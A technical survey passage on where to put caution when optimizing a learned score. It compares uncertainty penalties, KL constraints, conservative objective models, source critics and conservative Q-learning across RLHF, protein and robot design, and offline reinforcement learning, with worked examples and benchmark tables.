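# Conservative predictors or constrained optimizers: where to put caution when optimizing a learned score

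## Two places to be cautious when optimizing a learned score

Many machine-learning systems find good outputs in two steps. First, a model called the predictor learns from data to score candidates. A reward model, for example, learns from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer, and a design surrogate learns from laboratory measurements to predict how well an untested protein will work. Then a search, called the optimizer, looks for candidates with high scores. It may use gradient ascent or reinforcement learning, or just draw many samples and keep the highest-scoring one.

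No predictor is right everywhere, and the optimizer is more likely to select candidates that the predictor overrates. If the search continues, the predicted score keeps rising while the true score falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this stage overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Engineers can add caution in two places when optimizing a learned score. Predictor-side conservatism lowers the scores wherever the predictor may be wrong, then lets the optimizer search the lowered scores freely. Optimizer-side conservatism leaves the scores unchanged and limits how far or how hard the optimizer pushes to raise them.

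### How an accurate predictor misleads a search

A predictor can be very accurate on average and still need caution when it is optimized. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a small example. A treatment's dose can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its benefit rises in a straight line to a peak of 100 at dose 0.99, then drops to 0 at dose 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over the doses, fits a straight line through the origin. The line's root-mean-square error is about 6 points, so it easily passes any held-out test. But the line is highest at dose 1, so optimizing it selects that dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. Moving the peak closer to dose 1 can make the average error arbitrarily small without reducing this gap between predicted and true benefit.

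A held-out test averages the error over the distribution that produced the data. The optimizer's choices follow a different distribution, in this case a single point at the edge, and the test gave almost no information about the error at that point.

A richer model does not fix this. In a second example from Bastani and colleagues, refugees go to one of two cities, and their success in finding work depends on a personal trait, not on the city. Nearly all past refugees went to city B, so the data cannot separate the trait's general effect from an effect specific to city B. Ridge regression, a standard method that keeps coefficients small, splits the effect evenly between the two. The model's predictions are right for city B, which makes up almost all of the data, but its predictions for city A include only half of the trait's effect. It therefore recommends city A to everyone whose trait counts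 against them. The predicted gain from sending them there is not real, and it reappears each time the analyst refits the model on fresh data, because ridge regression makes the same split every time.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee placement at a realistic scale, with 33,000 training cases and 43 locations, and arranged the simulation so that no assignment could raise overall employment. A published placement algorithm still predicted gains of around 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent that studies had reported for real placements. An evaluation that scores assignments with the same model that chose them can therefore show gains where none exist. This does not prove that the real programmes fail, and the researchers behind one of them have since responded with estimates that do not rely on a predictor. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*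 (2025) recounts the effect's names in older literature, including the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and post-decision surprise.

### Lowering the score

In its simplest form, predictor-side conservatism replaces the predicted score with a penalized one:

maximize over x: r(x) − λ·u(x)

Here x is a candidate output, r(x) is its predicted score, u(x) estimates how wrong the predictor may be about x, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used the formula for reinforcement learning from logged data, where the learned model predicts how an environment responds to actions. They proved that if u is always at least as large as the model's actual error, and λ has the right scale, a policy's penalized return never exceeds its true return. Increasing the penalized return therefore raises a lower bound on the true return.

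That condition is important, and the practical version of the method does not guarantee it. It takes u from the learned model's own predicted variance, which may not bound the error. Another common source of u is an ensemble, a set of separately trained predictors whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a variance penalty helps only to the extent that the variance tracks the predictor's actual uncertainty, and that small ensembles give only a crude estimate. With five members, the relative error of the variance estimate is about 71 percent.

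Yu and colleagues liked the penalty because it is selective. It grows with estimated error, so a candidate far from the data is penalized little if the model seems reliable there. They wanted a system that could depart from the logged behaviour when something better lay outside it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same formula to language models, subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from a reward model's score before choosing among sampled responses.

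### Limiting the search

Optimizer-side conservatism needs a starting point from which to measure how far the search has gone. This is the reference policy, written π_ref, a probability distribution over outputs. For a language model it is usually the model as it stood before the optimization began. The standard formula is

maximize over π: E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the new policy and E_π[r(x)] its average predicted score. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two policies. For each output it takes the logarithm of the ratio π(x)/π_ref(x), and it averages these logarithms over the outputs that the new policy produces. The result is zero when the policies agree and grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

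*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this problem: π(x) is proportional to π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β). The optimizer reweights the reference policy by an exponential of the score. As β decreases, the weights go from nearly equal to dominated by high scores.

Best-of-N limits the search without a penalty term. It draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one that the predictor scores highest, so N alone sets the optimization strength. Researchers usually convert N into a divergence from the reference policy with the formula KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and 10 nats for N = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this value is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when each output is so improbable that the N draws rarely repeat. If the reference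 policy is a fair coin, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

KL divergence may be unreliable for comparing optimization methods, even when it is exact. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advise against using it to compare different optimizers. Other ways to limit the search include quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, and chi-squared penalties, which penalize the mean squared probability ratio.

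*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has often been used in reinforcement learning for language models. In each round, PPO samples outputs from the current policy and makes those that scored better than expected more probable. A clipping rule removes any incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set amount in that round, such as 20 percent.

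PPO's clip and a KL penalty both keep a new policy near an old one, but the clip measures from the previous round's policy. It approximates a trust region, a neighbourhood of that policy within which the current samples still give usable guidance. The neighbourhood moves with the policy after every round, so the clip doesn't limit how far the policy can drift over a few hundred rounds. A KL penalty toward the starting policy pulls back harder the further the policy gets from where it started. The two also serve different purposes. Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on simulated robots whose rewards came straight from the simulator, so there was no reward model to exploit. Clipping still raised the average normalized score from −0.39 to 0.82, because it prevented unstable learning.

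The two interact. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's built-in limit on each policy update also slows drift from the starting policy. In their experiments, this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why.

Early stopping is a cruder method that halts the search before it converges, either after a fixed number of steps or when an independent measure of quality begins to fall. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgement and found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. The larger model's score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the size of the penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

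### Two kinds of shift

Optimizing a learned score can produce outputs unlike those the predictor was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens with reward models, which learn from samples of the starting policy but then score samples from a policy that training has changed. The team therefore kept collecting human labels on the new outputs and retraining the reward model. On one summarization dataset, labelers preferred the policy trained this way 71 percent of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original outputs. On simpler tasks of continuing a text in a given style, the fresh labels made no real difference.

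Outputs can also be unfamiliar to a predictor because someone gives the system a new kind of input or task. Yu and colleagues describe this problem, noting that data for the target task may be missing or hard to collect. A reward model trained on comparisons of news summaries may misjudge summaries of contracts, even if those summaries come straight from the reference policy.

This difference affects where to put the caution. The shift caused by the optimizer grows with optimization strength and is zero without optimization, so limiting the search reduces it directly. The contract summaries are a problem even before optimization begins. At that point their divergence from the reference policy is zero, so a KL penalty does not detect the problem. An uncertainty estimate could in principle detect that contracts are unfamiliar, if it is reliable on such inputs.

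### A worked example with four outputs

Suppose a policy can produce only four outputs, A, B, C and D. The predictor is exactly right about A, B and C but badly wrong about D, which the reference policy produces once in a thousand draws. The predictor's average absolute error over the reference policy is only 0.011 points.

| Output | Reference probability | Predicted score | True score | Uncertainty | Penalized score, λ = 1 | Probability with KL penalty, β = 1 | Probability with KL penalty, β = 0.5 |
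|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 26% | 2% |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 36% | 7% |
| C | 0.099 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 32% | 18% |
| D | 0.001 | 6 | −5 | 4 | 2.0 | 6% | 73% |

Plain maximization picks D, the worst of the four outputs. The penalized score with λ = 1 picks C, the best, but this depends on the table's uncertainty estimate of 4 for D. If that estimate were 3, D's penalized score would rise to 3 and D would win again. D wins whenever the estimate falls below 3.5, so underestimating its uncertainty by more than one eighth is enough to change the choice, and D is the output with the least data.

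The KL penalty does not use the uncertainty column. With β = 1 it leaves D about 6 percent of the probability, and the average true score is 1.6, slightly better than the reference policy's 1.5. With β = 0.5 it gives D about 73 percent. The average predicted score rises from 2.3 to 5.1, while the average true score drops to −2.9. The change is so abrupt because the penalty's solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor, and halving β squares that factor. For D it goes from about 400 to about 160,000. Best-of-N behaves similarly as N grows. The chance of selecting D is 1 percent for N = 10, about 10 percent for N = 100 and 63 percent for N = 1,000.

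So one placement depends on the uncertainty estimate and the other on the strength setting. The numbers are invented and cannot rank the two.

### What information the caution uses

The line between the placements can look like a matter of bookkeeping. Ziegler and colleagues implement the KL penalty as a change to the reward. Their optimizer maximizes

R(x) = r(x) − β·log(π(x)/π_ref(x))

and this, too, is a predicted score with something taken off. In the example with β = 1, the deduction for D at the solution comes to 4.2 points, almost the same as the 4 points that the uncertainty penalty takes off.

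The two deductions use different information, though, because predictor-side caution relies on an estimate of the predictor's likely error and optimizer-side caution relies on distance from a reference. The KL deduction of 4.2 points depends only on how often the new policy and the reference policy produce D. It would be just as large if the predictor were right and D deserved its score of 6, whereas an accurate uncertainty estimate would then deduct almost nothing. If the predictor were badly wrong about A, which makes up 60 percent of the reference policy's output, an accurate uncertainty estimate would lower A's score. The KL term would raise it, because the new policy produces A less often than the reference policy did.

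Some methods apply caution in both places. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) limits how far a language model may move from its reference policy, and tightens the limit for responses on which the reward model is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues derive an uncertainty penalty equal to the variance of the score divided by 2β, and for simplicity they set β equal to the coefficient on the KL term. They add that the two coefficients need not be equal, since one controls how far the policy may move from the reference and the other controls how much to distrust the scores.

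## Designing proteins and robots with a model trained to underrate unfamiliar designs

If a predictor never overestimates, an optimizer can't exploit it, however hard it searches. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, give a short proof for policies learned from logged data, and the same algebra works for designs. Let f(x) be the true score of a design x and f̂(x) its predicted score. Let x* be the best design and x̂ the one that the optimizer selects. The loss from getting x̂ instead of x* is

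f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + [f̂(x*) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the predictor underestimates the best design. The second can't be positive, because x̂ has the highest predicted score. The third is the amount by which the predictor overestimates x̂, which can't be positive if the predictor never overestimates. In that case, the loss is at most the first bracket, f(x*) − f̂(x*).

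A weak optimizer may stop before it reaches the highest predicted score, which can make the second bracket positive. Searching harder shrinks that bracket, but with an ordinary predictor it also tends to increase the third, which is how overoptimization happens. With a predictor that never overestimates, the third bracket stays at or below zero, and a stronger optimizer can only improve the guarantee.

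The argument requires a lower bound on the true score at x̂. We don't know in advance which design x̂ will be, so in practice the bound must hold for every design the optimizer can reach. It must also be reasonably tight at the best design. A predictor that gives every design a score of minus one million never overestimates, but its bound is too loose to be useful. In the four-output example, the penalized score was not a lower bound for D, because it was 2.0 when D's true score was −5. The uncertainty penalty led to the right choice only because C's penalized score was higher than D's.

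Li and colleagues obtain a valid lower bound by assuming that the true reward is a linear function of known features. They collect all the coefficients that are plausible given the data, then score each policy by its worst value under any of them. If the true coefficients are in this set, no policy's score exceeds its true value, even if the policy chooses actions that are rare in the data. In the simplest case, the method takes an action's average observed reward and subtracts an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data. A neural network that scores proteins or robots does not satisfy the linearity assumption, so it needs another source of pessimism.

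### Training the predictor against gradient ascent

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the network to underrate unfamiliar designs. They start with a fixed set of designs and their measured scores, and cannot measure anything new until the search is over. Their approach builds on conservative Q-learning, a method for reinforcement learning from logged data.

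Each round of training begins with designs from the dataset. The algorithm runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from each one, changing the design in whatever direction raises the current predicted score. It then adjusts the network to lower the scores of the designs where the ascent ended, raise the scores of the designs in the dataset, and fit the measured scores. The next round repeats the ascent, because the adjusted network may lead it somewhere else. The full training objective is

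minimize over f̂: α·(E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)]) + ½·E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²]

where D is the dataset, y is a measured score and μ is the distribution of ascent endpoints. Raising scores on the dataset prevents the network from underrating everything. The weight α sets how much pessimism counts against accuracy. If α is too small, the network still overrates the endpoints. If it is too large, every design outside the dataset looks bad and the search cannot leave the data.

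The right α depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between tasks. Trabucco and colleagues therefore standardize the scores and set a limit τ on the gap E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)], and the algorithm adjusts α during training to keep the gap within that limit. They used τ = 0.5 for all continuous tasks and τ = 2.0 for all discrete ones. A limit of 0.5 lets the endpoints score, on average, half a standard deviation above the data. Surprisingly, a larger τ made the search more stable in their tests, even though it permits a larger gap and so should make the model less pessimistic.

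Unlike the penalties in the previous section, this method needs no estimate of uncertainty and uses the endpoints of the ascent instead. Because these designs have no measured scores, training cannot distinguish those the network overrates from new designs that really are good, so it lowers the predicted scores of both.

### Results on Design-Bench

Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from the benchmark suite in *Design-Bench* (2022). Three involve biological sequences: a fluorescent protein, an 8-letter DNA sequence that should bind to a particular protein, and a 50-letter sequence that affects protein production. In a fourth, the goal is to design a superconductor with a high critical temperature. In Ant Morphology and D'Kitty Morphology, the goal is to design the body shape of a walking robot, with 60 and 56 adjustable parameters respectively. In Hopper Controller,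 the goal is to choose the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a simulated hopping robot, and the dataset has only 3,200 examples.

Each method proposed 128 designs, and its result on a task was the highest true score among them, averaged over eight trials. For the fluorescent protein, the 50-letter sequence and the superconductor, the "true" score came from another learned model, similar to the larger reward model that Gao and colleagues used in place of human judgement.

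The comparison included two methods that use a generative model, a network that learns to produce designs like those in the data. CbAS (conditioning by adaptive sampling) gradually shifts such a model toward designs with high predicted scores. Model inversion networks learn to produce a design from a desired score, then search over scores instead of designs.

| Method | Form of caution | Average, best of 128 | Average, median of 128 | Ant Morphology, median | Hopper Controller, median |
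|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative objective models | Pessimism trained into the predictor | 0.985 | 0.590 | 0.519 | 0.375 |
| Gradient ascent on an ensemble's mean | Averaging only | 0.852 | 0.528 | 0.187 | 0.243 |
| Gradient ascent on an ensemble's minimum | Lowest of several predictions | 0.829 | 0.529 | 0.185 | 0.222 |
| Plain gradient ascent | None | 0.750 | 0.464 | 0.134 | 0.092 |
| Model inversion networks | Generative model produces the designs | 0.745 | 0.574 | 0.618 | 0.352 |
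| CbAS | Generative model limits the search | 0.699 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.015 |

The conservative method had the highest average on both measures, but its lead over model inversion networks was small for the median design. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's predictions also makes the predictor more conservative, but it did no better than taking the mean. In this test, ensembles helped by averaging out errors.

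The methods ranked differently on the two robot tasks. On Ant Morphology, the best design in the dataset scored 0.565. The best of plain gradient ascent's 128 designs scored only 0.293, while CbAS reached 0.876. On Hopper Controller, where the best design in the dataset scored 1.0, CbAS reached only 0.141, while plain gradient ascent reached 1.035 and gradient ascent on the ensemble's mean reached 1.586. Trabucco and colleagues attribute failures like that of CbAS to the difficulty of modelling which designs are valid when a design has thousands of dimensions.

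Hopper Controller also has a large effect on the averages. Trabucco and colleagues report a gain of about 1.3 times over the best earlier method on this task, which implies a score near 2.06, while most scores on the other tasks are below 1. Without it, the conservative method averages about 0.81 and CbAS about 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the ensemble's mean and 0.70 for plain gradient ascent. Nearly all of the conservative method's lead over CbAS therefore comes from this one task. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) excludes Hopper Controller because of a problem with how the benchmark normalizes its scores, and notes that other recent comparisons exclude it too.

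Trabucco and colleagues also varied the number of ascent steps and tracked the true score, which the algorithm never uses. With an ordinary predictor, the true score was good at a well-chosen number of steps but soon fell as the ascent continued, whereas with the conservative predictor it stayed high. This matters because nobody can tell when to stop without new measurements. The conservative predictor also needed fewer final tests. On Hopper Controller, it came close to its best score with 55 designs, while the ordinary predictor needed about twice as many to reach a lower score.

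### A lower bound along one path

The step-count test changes how long the search runs, but the search still uses gradient ascent, as the adversary did in training. Trabucco and colleagues deliberately matched the two, using 50 steps for both, which keeps the final search in the region where training has lowered the scores.

Their proof has the same limit. It shows that, with a large enough α, the average predicted score of the ascent endpoints is no higher than their average true score. The proof uses an idealized model of how neural networks learn, and the practical version sets α through τ, which may leave α too small. The final search also starts from the best designs in the dataset instead of typical ones, which adds an offset to the bound that grows with the distance between the selected design and the endpoints reached from other designs.

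Even without those complications, a bound on the average is too weak for the three-bracket argument. Suppose the ascent ends at ten designs, and the predictor underrates nine of them by 1 point and overrates the tenth by 9 points. The average error is zero, so the bound holds. But an optimizer that selects the highest predicted score may well select the tenth design, and the bound doesn't limit how bad that design is.

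There is still a theoretical case for concentrating on the optimizer's path. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier proofs that any algorithm can make a bad choice despite good average accuracy, as in the dosing example. For one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a learner can become accurate on average from a manageable number of samples, but no algorithm can use a manageable number to guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum.

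Qian and colleagues then prove that accuracy along the optimizer's own path is sufficient in three settings. One is gradient descent on a convex function, where the final result exceeds the true minimum by at most

(G + ζ)·D/√T + ζ·D

Here G is the steepest slope of the true function, D is the width of the search space, T is the number of steps, and ζ is an upper bound on the error in the predictor's slope at the points the search visits. With G = 1, D = 1 and ζ = 0.05, the bound is 0.155 after 100 steps and about 0.06 after 10,000. A longer search lowers the bound as long as the error stays within ζ along the longer path.

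This supports training a predictor at the points the search will visit. But Qian and colleagues define their condition for a particular algorithm, because different algorithms visit different points. They also require the predictor to be accurate along the search path, whereas Trabucco and colleagues train a pessimistic one, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to conservative objective models.

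Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, identify a different problem. Lowering scores at the endpoints and raising them on the data is almost the same as training a network to recognize what the data look like. The model's single score therefore has to represent both how plausible a design is and how good it is, and α sets how much each counts. They tested this on points in a plane, where only points on a spiral were valid and the best scores lay near its centre. They found it hard to choose an α that gave points both on the spiral and near the centre.

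Their solution uses two networks. One learns a density p(x), which is high for designs like those in the data, and the other is an ordinary predictor f̂(x). They sample designs with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(w·f̂(x)), where w sets how much the score counts. This distribution solves the KL-penalized problem from the previous section, with p as the reference policy and w = 1/β. This moves the caution from the predictor to the search. In a two-dimensional toy problem, samples drawn with moderate values of w moved toward the centre while staying on the spiral, but this is weak evidence about proteins.

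### Constraining the search with a critic

Full-scale tests of this alternative exist. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, leave the predictor unchanged and train a second network, called a source critic, to give higher values to designs from the dataset than to designs from the optimizer. The search must then

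maximize over x: f̂(x), subject to c(x) ≥ E_D[c(x′)]

where c is the critic. A design qualifies only if it looks at least as much like the data as the average design in the dataset does. In practice, the algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty and recalculates its weight as the search proceeds. It also retrains the critic on the optimizer's latest proposals. This is an important difference from conservative objective models, because the critic adapts to whatever optimizer is running, while a conservative predictor keeps the pessimism it acquired in training.

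One of their tasks was to design a molecule that repels water. Only 6.7 percent of the molecules in the dataset contained a carbon ring, and 2.7 percent contained two or more. The predictor's root-mean-square error was 4.6 over the whole dataset but 25.5 for molecules with at least two rings. An unconstrained search proposed a molecule with two rings, even though rings reduce the true score. The constrained search proposed a long chain with no rings. Its true score was 22.1, compared with 11.3 for the best molecule in the dataset.

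Yao and colleagues compared 16 methods on eight tasks, five of them from Design-Bench. The source critic had the best average rank when combined with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to choose which candidates to try next. With one final design per method, this combination had an average rank of 3.8, and conservative objective models came second with 5.5. With 128 final designs, the combination improved to 3.0, while conservative objective models fell to 8.5.

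Much of this advantage may come from the optimizer. When Yao and colleagues combined the critic with gradient ascent, its average rank was 7.4 in the one-design test and 7.6 in the 128-design test, worse than conservative objective models in the first and slightly better in the second. The critic did improve both optimizers. Without it, gradient ascent ranked 9.0 and 11.0, and Bayesian optimization ranked 8.8 and 6.6.

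The penalty weight sets the strength of the constraint. None of the fixed weights Yao and colleagues tried worked best on every task, so they recalculate the weight during the search.

In most design problems, unfamiliar inputs come only from the search. In one of the eight tasks, they could also come from new patients, because the optimizer had to choose the best dose of the blood thinner warfarin for patients whose characteristics it could not change. With one proposed dose per patient, plain gradient ascent averaged 0.86, conservative objective models 0.72 and the critic with Bayesian optimization 0.60. Results varied too much between runs for these differences to mean much, but neither form of caution clearly helped with new patients.

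### The same predictors under six optimizers

*Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) tests the two placements more fairly by holding the tasks fixed and changing only the optimizer. It covers six tasks, five of them from Design-Bench. The optimizers are two gradient methods (plain gradient ascent and Adam), two evolutionary methods that mutate and select designs (CMA-ES and CoSyNE) and two versions of Bayesian optimization. The table gives the average improvement of the best of 128 designs over the best design in the dataset.

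| Optimizer | Ordinary predictor | Conservative predictor | Ordinary predictor with source critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6.8 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Adam | 0.5 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| CMA-ES | 14.4 | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| CoSyNE | −0.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Bayesian optimization, expected improvement | 18.7 | 17.9 | 20.8 |
| Bayesian optimization, upper confidence bound | 19.4 | 18.6 | 20.2 |

The conservative predictor helped considerably with both gradient methods, the kind of search used in its training. It halved the improvement from CMA-ES and did slightly worse than an ordinary predictor with Bayesian optimization. By average rank, it came first among the study's eight approaches with gradient ascent and last with CMA-ES and both versions of Bayesian optimization.

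We would expect this if the conservative predictor underrates mainly the designs that gradient ascent reaches. The averages can't prove that explanation, because conservative training might also have made the predictor less accurate in general, and gradient ascent might have benefited enough from the caution to outweigh the lost accuracy. The explanation also doesn't fully account for CoSyNE, which uses no gradients but still had a better average with the conservative predictor.

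The source critic improved the average with all six optimizers, but some of the gains were small and uneven across tasks. With Adam and with the upper-confidence-bound version of Bayesian optimization, the critic had a worse average rank than no caution. All three researchers had helped develop the source critic, so they had a stake in the result.

The choice of optimizer mattered more than either form of caution. An ordinary predictor with Bayesian optimization improved on the data by about 19 points, compared with 12.3 for a conservative predictor with gradient ascent. The more sophisticated search therefore did not simply exploit the predictor's errors more. This may be partly because, on the discrete tasks, every optimizer searched the internal space of a generative model trained on the data, which already provides some protection against implausible designs.

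The study's own method combines the critic with a KL penalty toward the dataset, giving extra weight to high-scoring designs. It had or tied for the highest average improvement with five of the six optimizers. Its median design was less competitive, which Yao and colleagues accept as a trade-off for proposing a more varied set.

### Newer methods

By 2026, conservative objective models had become a standard baseline. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) compares its method with them and with CbAS, but *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) restricts its comparison to methods published since 2024. Several newer methods put at least part of the caution into how they generate designs. One of them, DEMO, lets an optimizer propose designs and then uses a diffusion model to pull them back toward the data. *Black-Box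 Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) uses DEMO as a baseline.

Qian and colleagues put caution in both the predictor and the optimizer. Their method links designs in the dataset into paths of increasing score, guided by an ensemble's slopes and adjusted for its uncertainty. A diffusion model then learns from whole paths and generates new ones that end in high-scoring designs. Across five Design-Bench tasks, the method's average rank of 3.1 was the best of 25 methods. This is a strong result, but it comes from the method's designers, as do the winning results of Trabucco and colleagues in 2021 and of the source critic in 2024.

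## Learning from logged data: pessimistic values against policies held near the data

A protein design gets one score, but a robot or a doctor takes a series of actions, and an early action may matter mainly for what it makes possible later. Offline reinforcement learning aims to learn good sequences of actions from a fixed log of past decisions, without trying new actions during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists robotics, healthcare and autonomous driving as areas where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

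Each entry in the log records a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′. The predictor is a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. This total weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The optimizer changes π so that it chooses actions with high values.

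### Estimates built on other estimates

The log doesn't show what would happen over the long run under a new policy. Most methods therefore take one real step from the log and use the value function itself to estimate the rest:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

The reward and the next state come from the log, but the current policy chooses a′. Training corrects Q only at logged actions, and a′ may not be one of them. Because the policy is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, it tends to choose an a′ whose value Q overestimates. The overestimate then enters the target for (s, a) and, through it, the targets for earlier actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner can't try the overrated action and discover its real value, as an ordinary reinforcement learner eventually would.

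Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show that the error at one step is at most the fitting error there plus γ times the error at the next step. If γ is 0.99 and every step adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. According to *Improving TD3-BC* (2022), accumulated error can make learning collapse completely.

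In the design problems, the optimizer could exploit the predictor's errors but usually didn't create new ones. Here it does both, because the policy's choices determine which values enter the training targets. Limiting the policy therefore also makes the predictor more accurate.

Neither form of caution fully handles unfamiliar states. Kumar and colleagues note that training only evaluates states from the log, so only the actions can be unfamiliar during training. Once deployed, the policy may also reach states that the log doesn't contain.

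### Lowering the values of actions outside the data

Conservative objective models took their training objective from conservative Q-learning. In the original, Kumar and colleagues lower the values of the policy's actions instead of the scores of ascent endpoints, and raise the values of logged actions:

minimize over Q: α·(E_{s∼D, a∼π}[Q(s, a)] − E_{(s,a)∼D}[Q(s, a)]) + ½·E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

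D is now the log, and the target is r + γ·Q(s′, a′). If a table stores a separate value for every state and action, one round of minimization gives

Q(s, a) = target − α·(π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1)

where π_D(a|s) is the share of logged decisions in state s that chose a. Suppose the log has action A 90 percent of the time and action B 10 percent, and the new policy always chooses B. The ratio for B is 10, so its value falls by 9α. The ratio for A is 0, so its value rises by α. If the new policy always chose A instead, A's value would fall by only 0.11α. A policy that copied the log's proportions would leave both values unchanged.

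The method can therefore overrate A, a logged action that the policy avoids. Kumar and colleagues accept this because training the policy requires only the policy's average value. They prove that this average is a lower bound on the true value if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. As with designs, this stops the optimizer from exploiting overestimates. Leaving out the term that raises the values of logged actions would give a lower bound for every action, but the estimates would be more pessimistic, with B's value falling by 10α.

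At each step, the average deduction for the new policy is α·E_π[π/π_D − 1], which is α times the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the logged behaviour. The caution is therefore in the predictor, but it depends on distance from a reference policy, not on an estimate of error. For a given α, B loses 9α whether the log contains ten examples of it or ten thousand. The theory does allow a smaller α as the data grow, because there is less sampling error to outweigh.

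The main proof assumes a table of values and a log in which every action has some chance of appearing. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear functions and to an idealized model of neural networks. One of their practical versions replaces the policy's average value with log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation to the highest value in a state, so the penalty falls mainly on the actions with the highest current value estimates. They report that the method often achieved two to five times the return of earlier ones, especially on logs that mixed several kinds of behaviour.

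### Adding imitation to the policy's objective

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the caution in the optimizer. They start from TD3, an established algorithm for problems with continuous actions such as motor commands, and train the policy to

maximize over π: E_{(s,a)∼D}[λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

The squared term penalizes the policy for departing from the logged action. Training on that term alone is called behaviour cloning, which is the "BC" in TD3+BC. The weight λ sets how much the predicted value counts relative to imitation. TD3+BC also divides the values by their average size, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes, so that the balance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The only other change is to standardize the measurements that describe each state. Fujimoto and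 Gu report that TD3+BC runs in less than half the time of earlier methods.

Suppose the logged action is 0 and the predicted value Q rises linearly with slope g. With the imitation term −x², the objective for an action x is λ·g·x − x², which is highest at x = λ·g/2. If Q stays fixed, the policy stops there however long training continues. But if the predicted slope is ten times too steep, the policy moves ten times too far, so the imitation term protects against long training better than against large errors in Q.

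Squared distance also handles mixed behaviour poorly. If half the logged drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, minimizing it pulls the policy toward the middle. Earlier policy constraints, including BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) and BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), instead try to keep the policy among actions that the log supports. They can allow both left and right without allowing the middle, but some need an extra generative model to identify the supported actions.

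Both methods put some caution in the values and some in the policy. TD3 trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates in its targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this already reduces overestimation before the imitation term restricts the policy. Conservative Q-learning begins by training the policy purely on imitation. When Fujimoto and Gu removed this and several other implementation changes from conservative Q-learning, its performance fell sharply on many tasks. They suspect that its developers chose these changes with the benchmark in mind. Some of the method's success may therefore come from these changes rather than from pessimistic values.

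### Results on poor and mixed data

Most comparisons use D4RL, a benchmark that includes the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The "random" logs come from an untrained policy and the "medium" logs from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" logs contain the varied behaviour collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" logs combine medium and expert behaviour.

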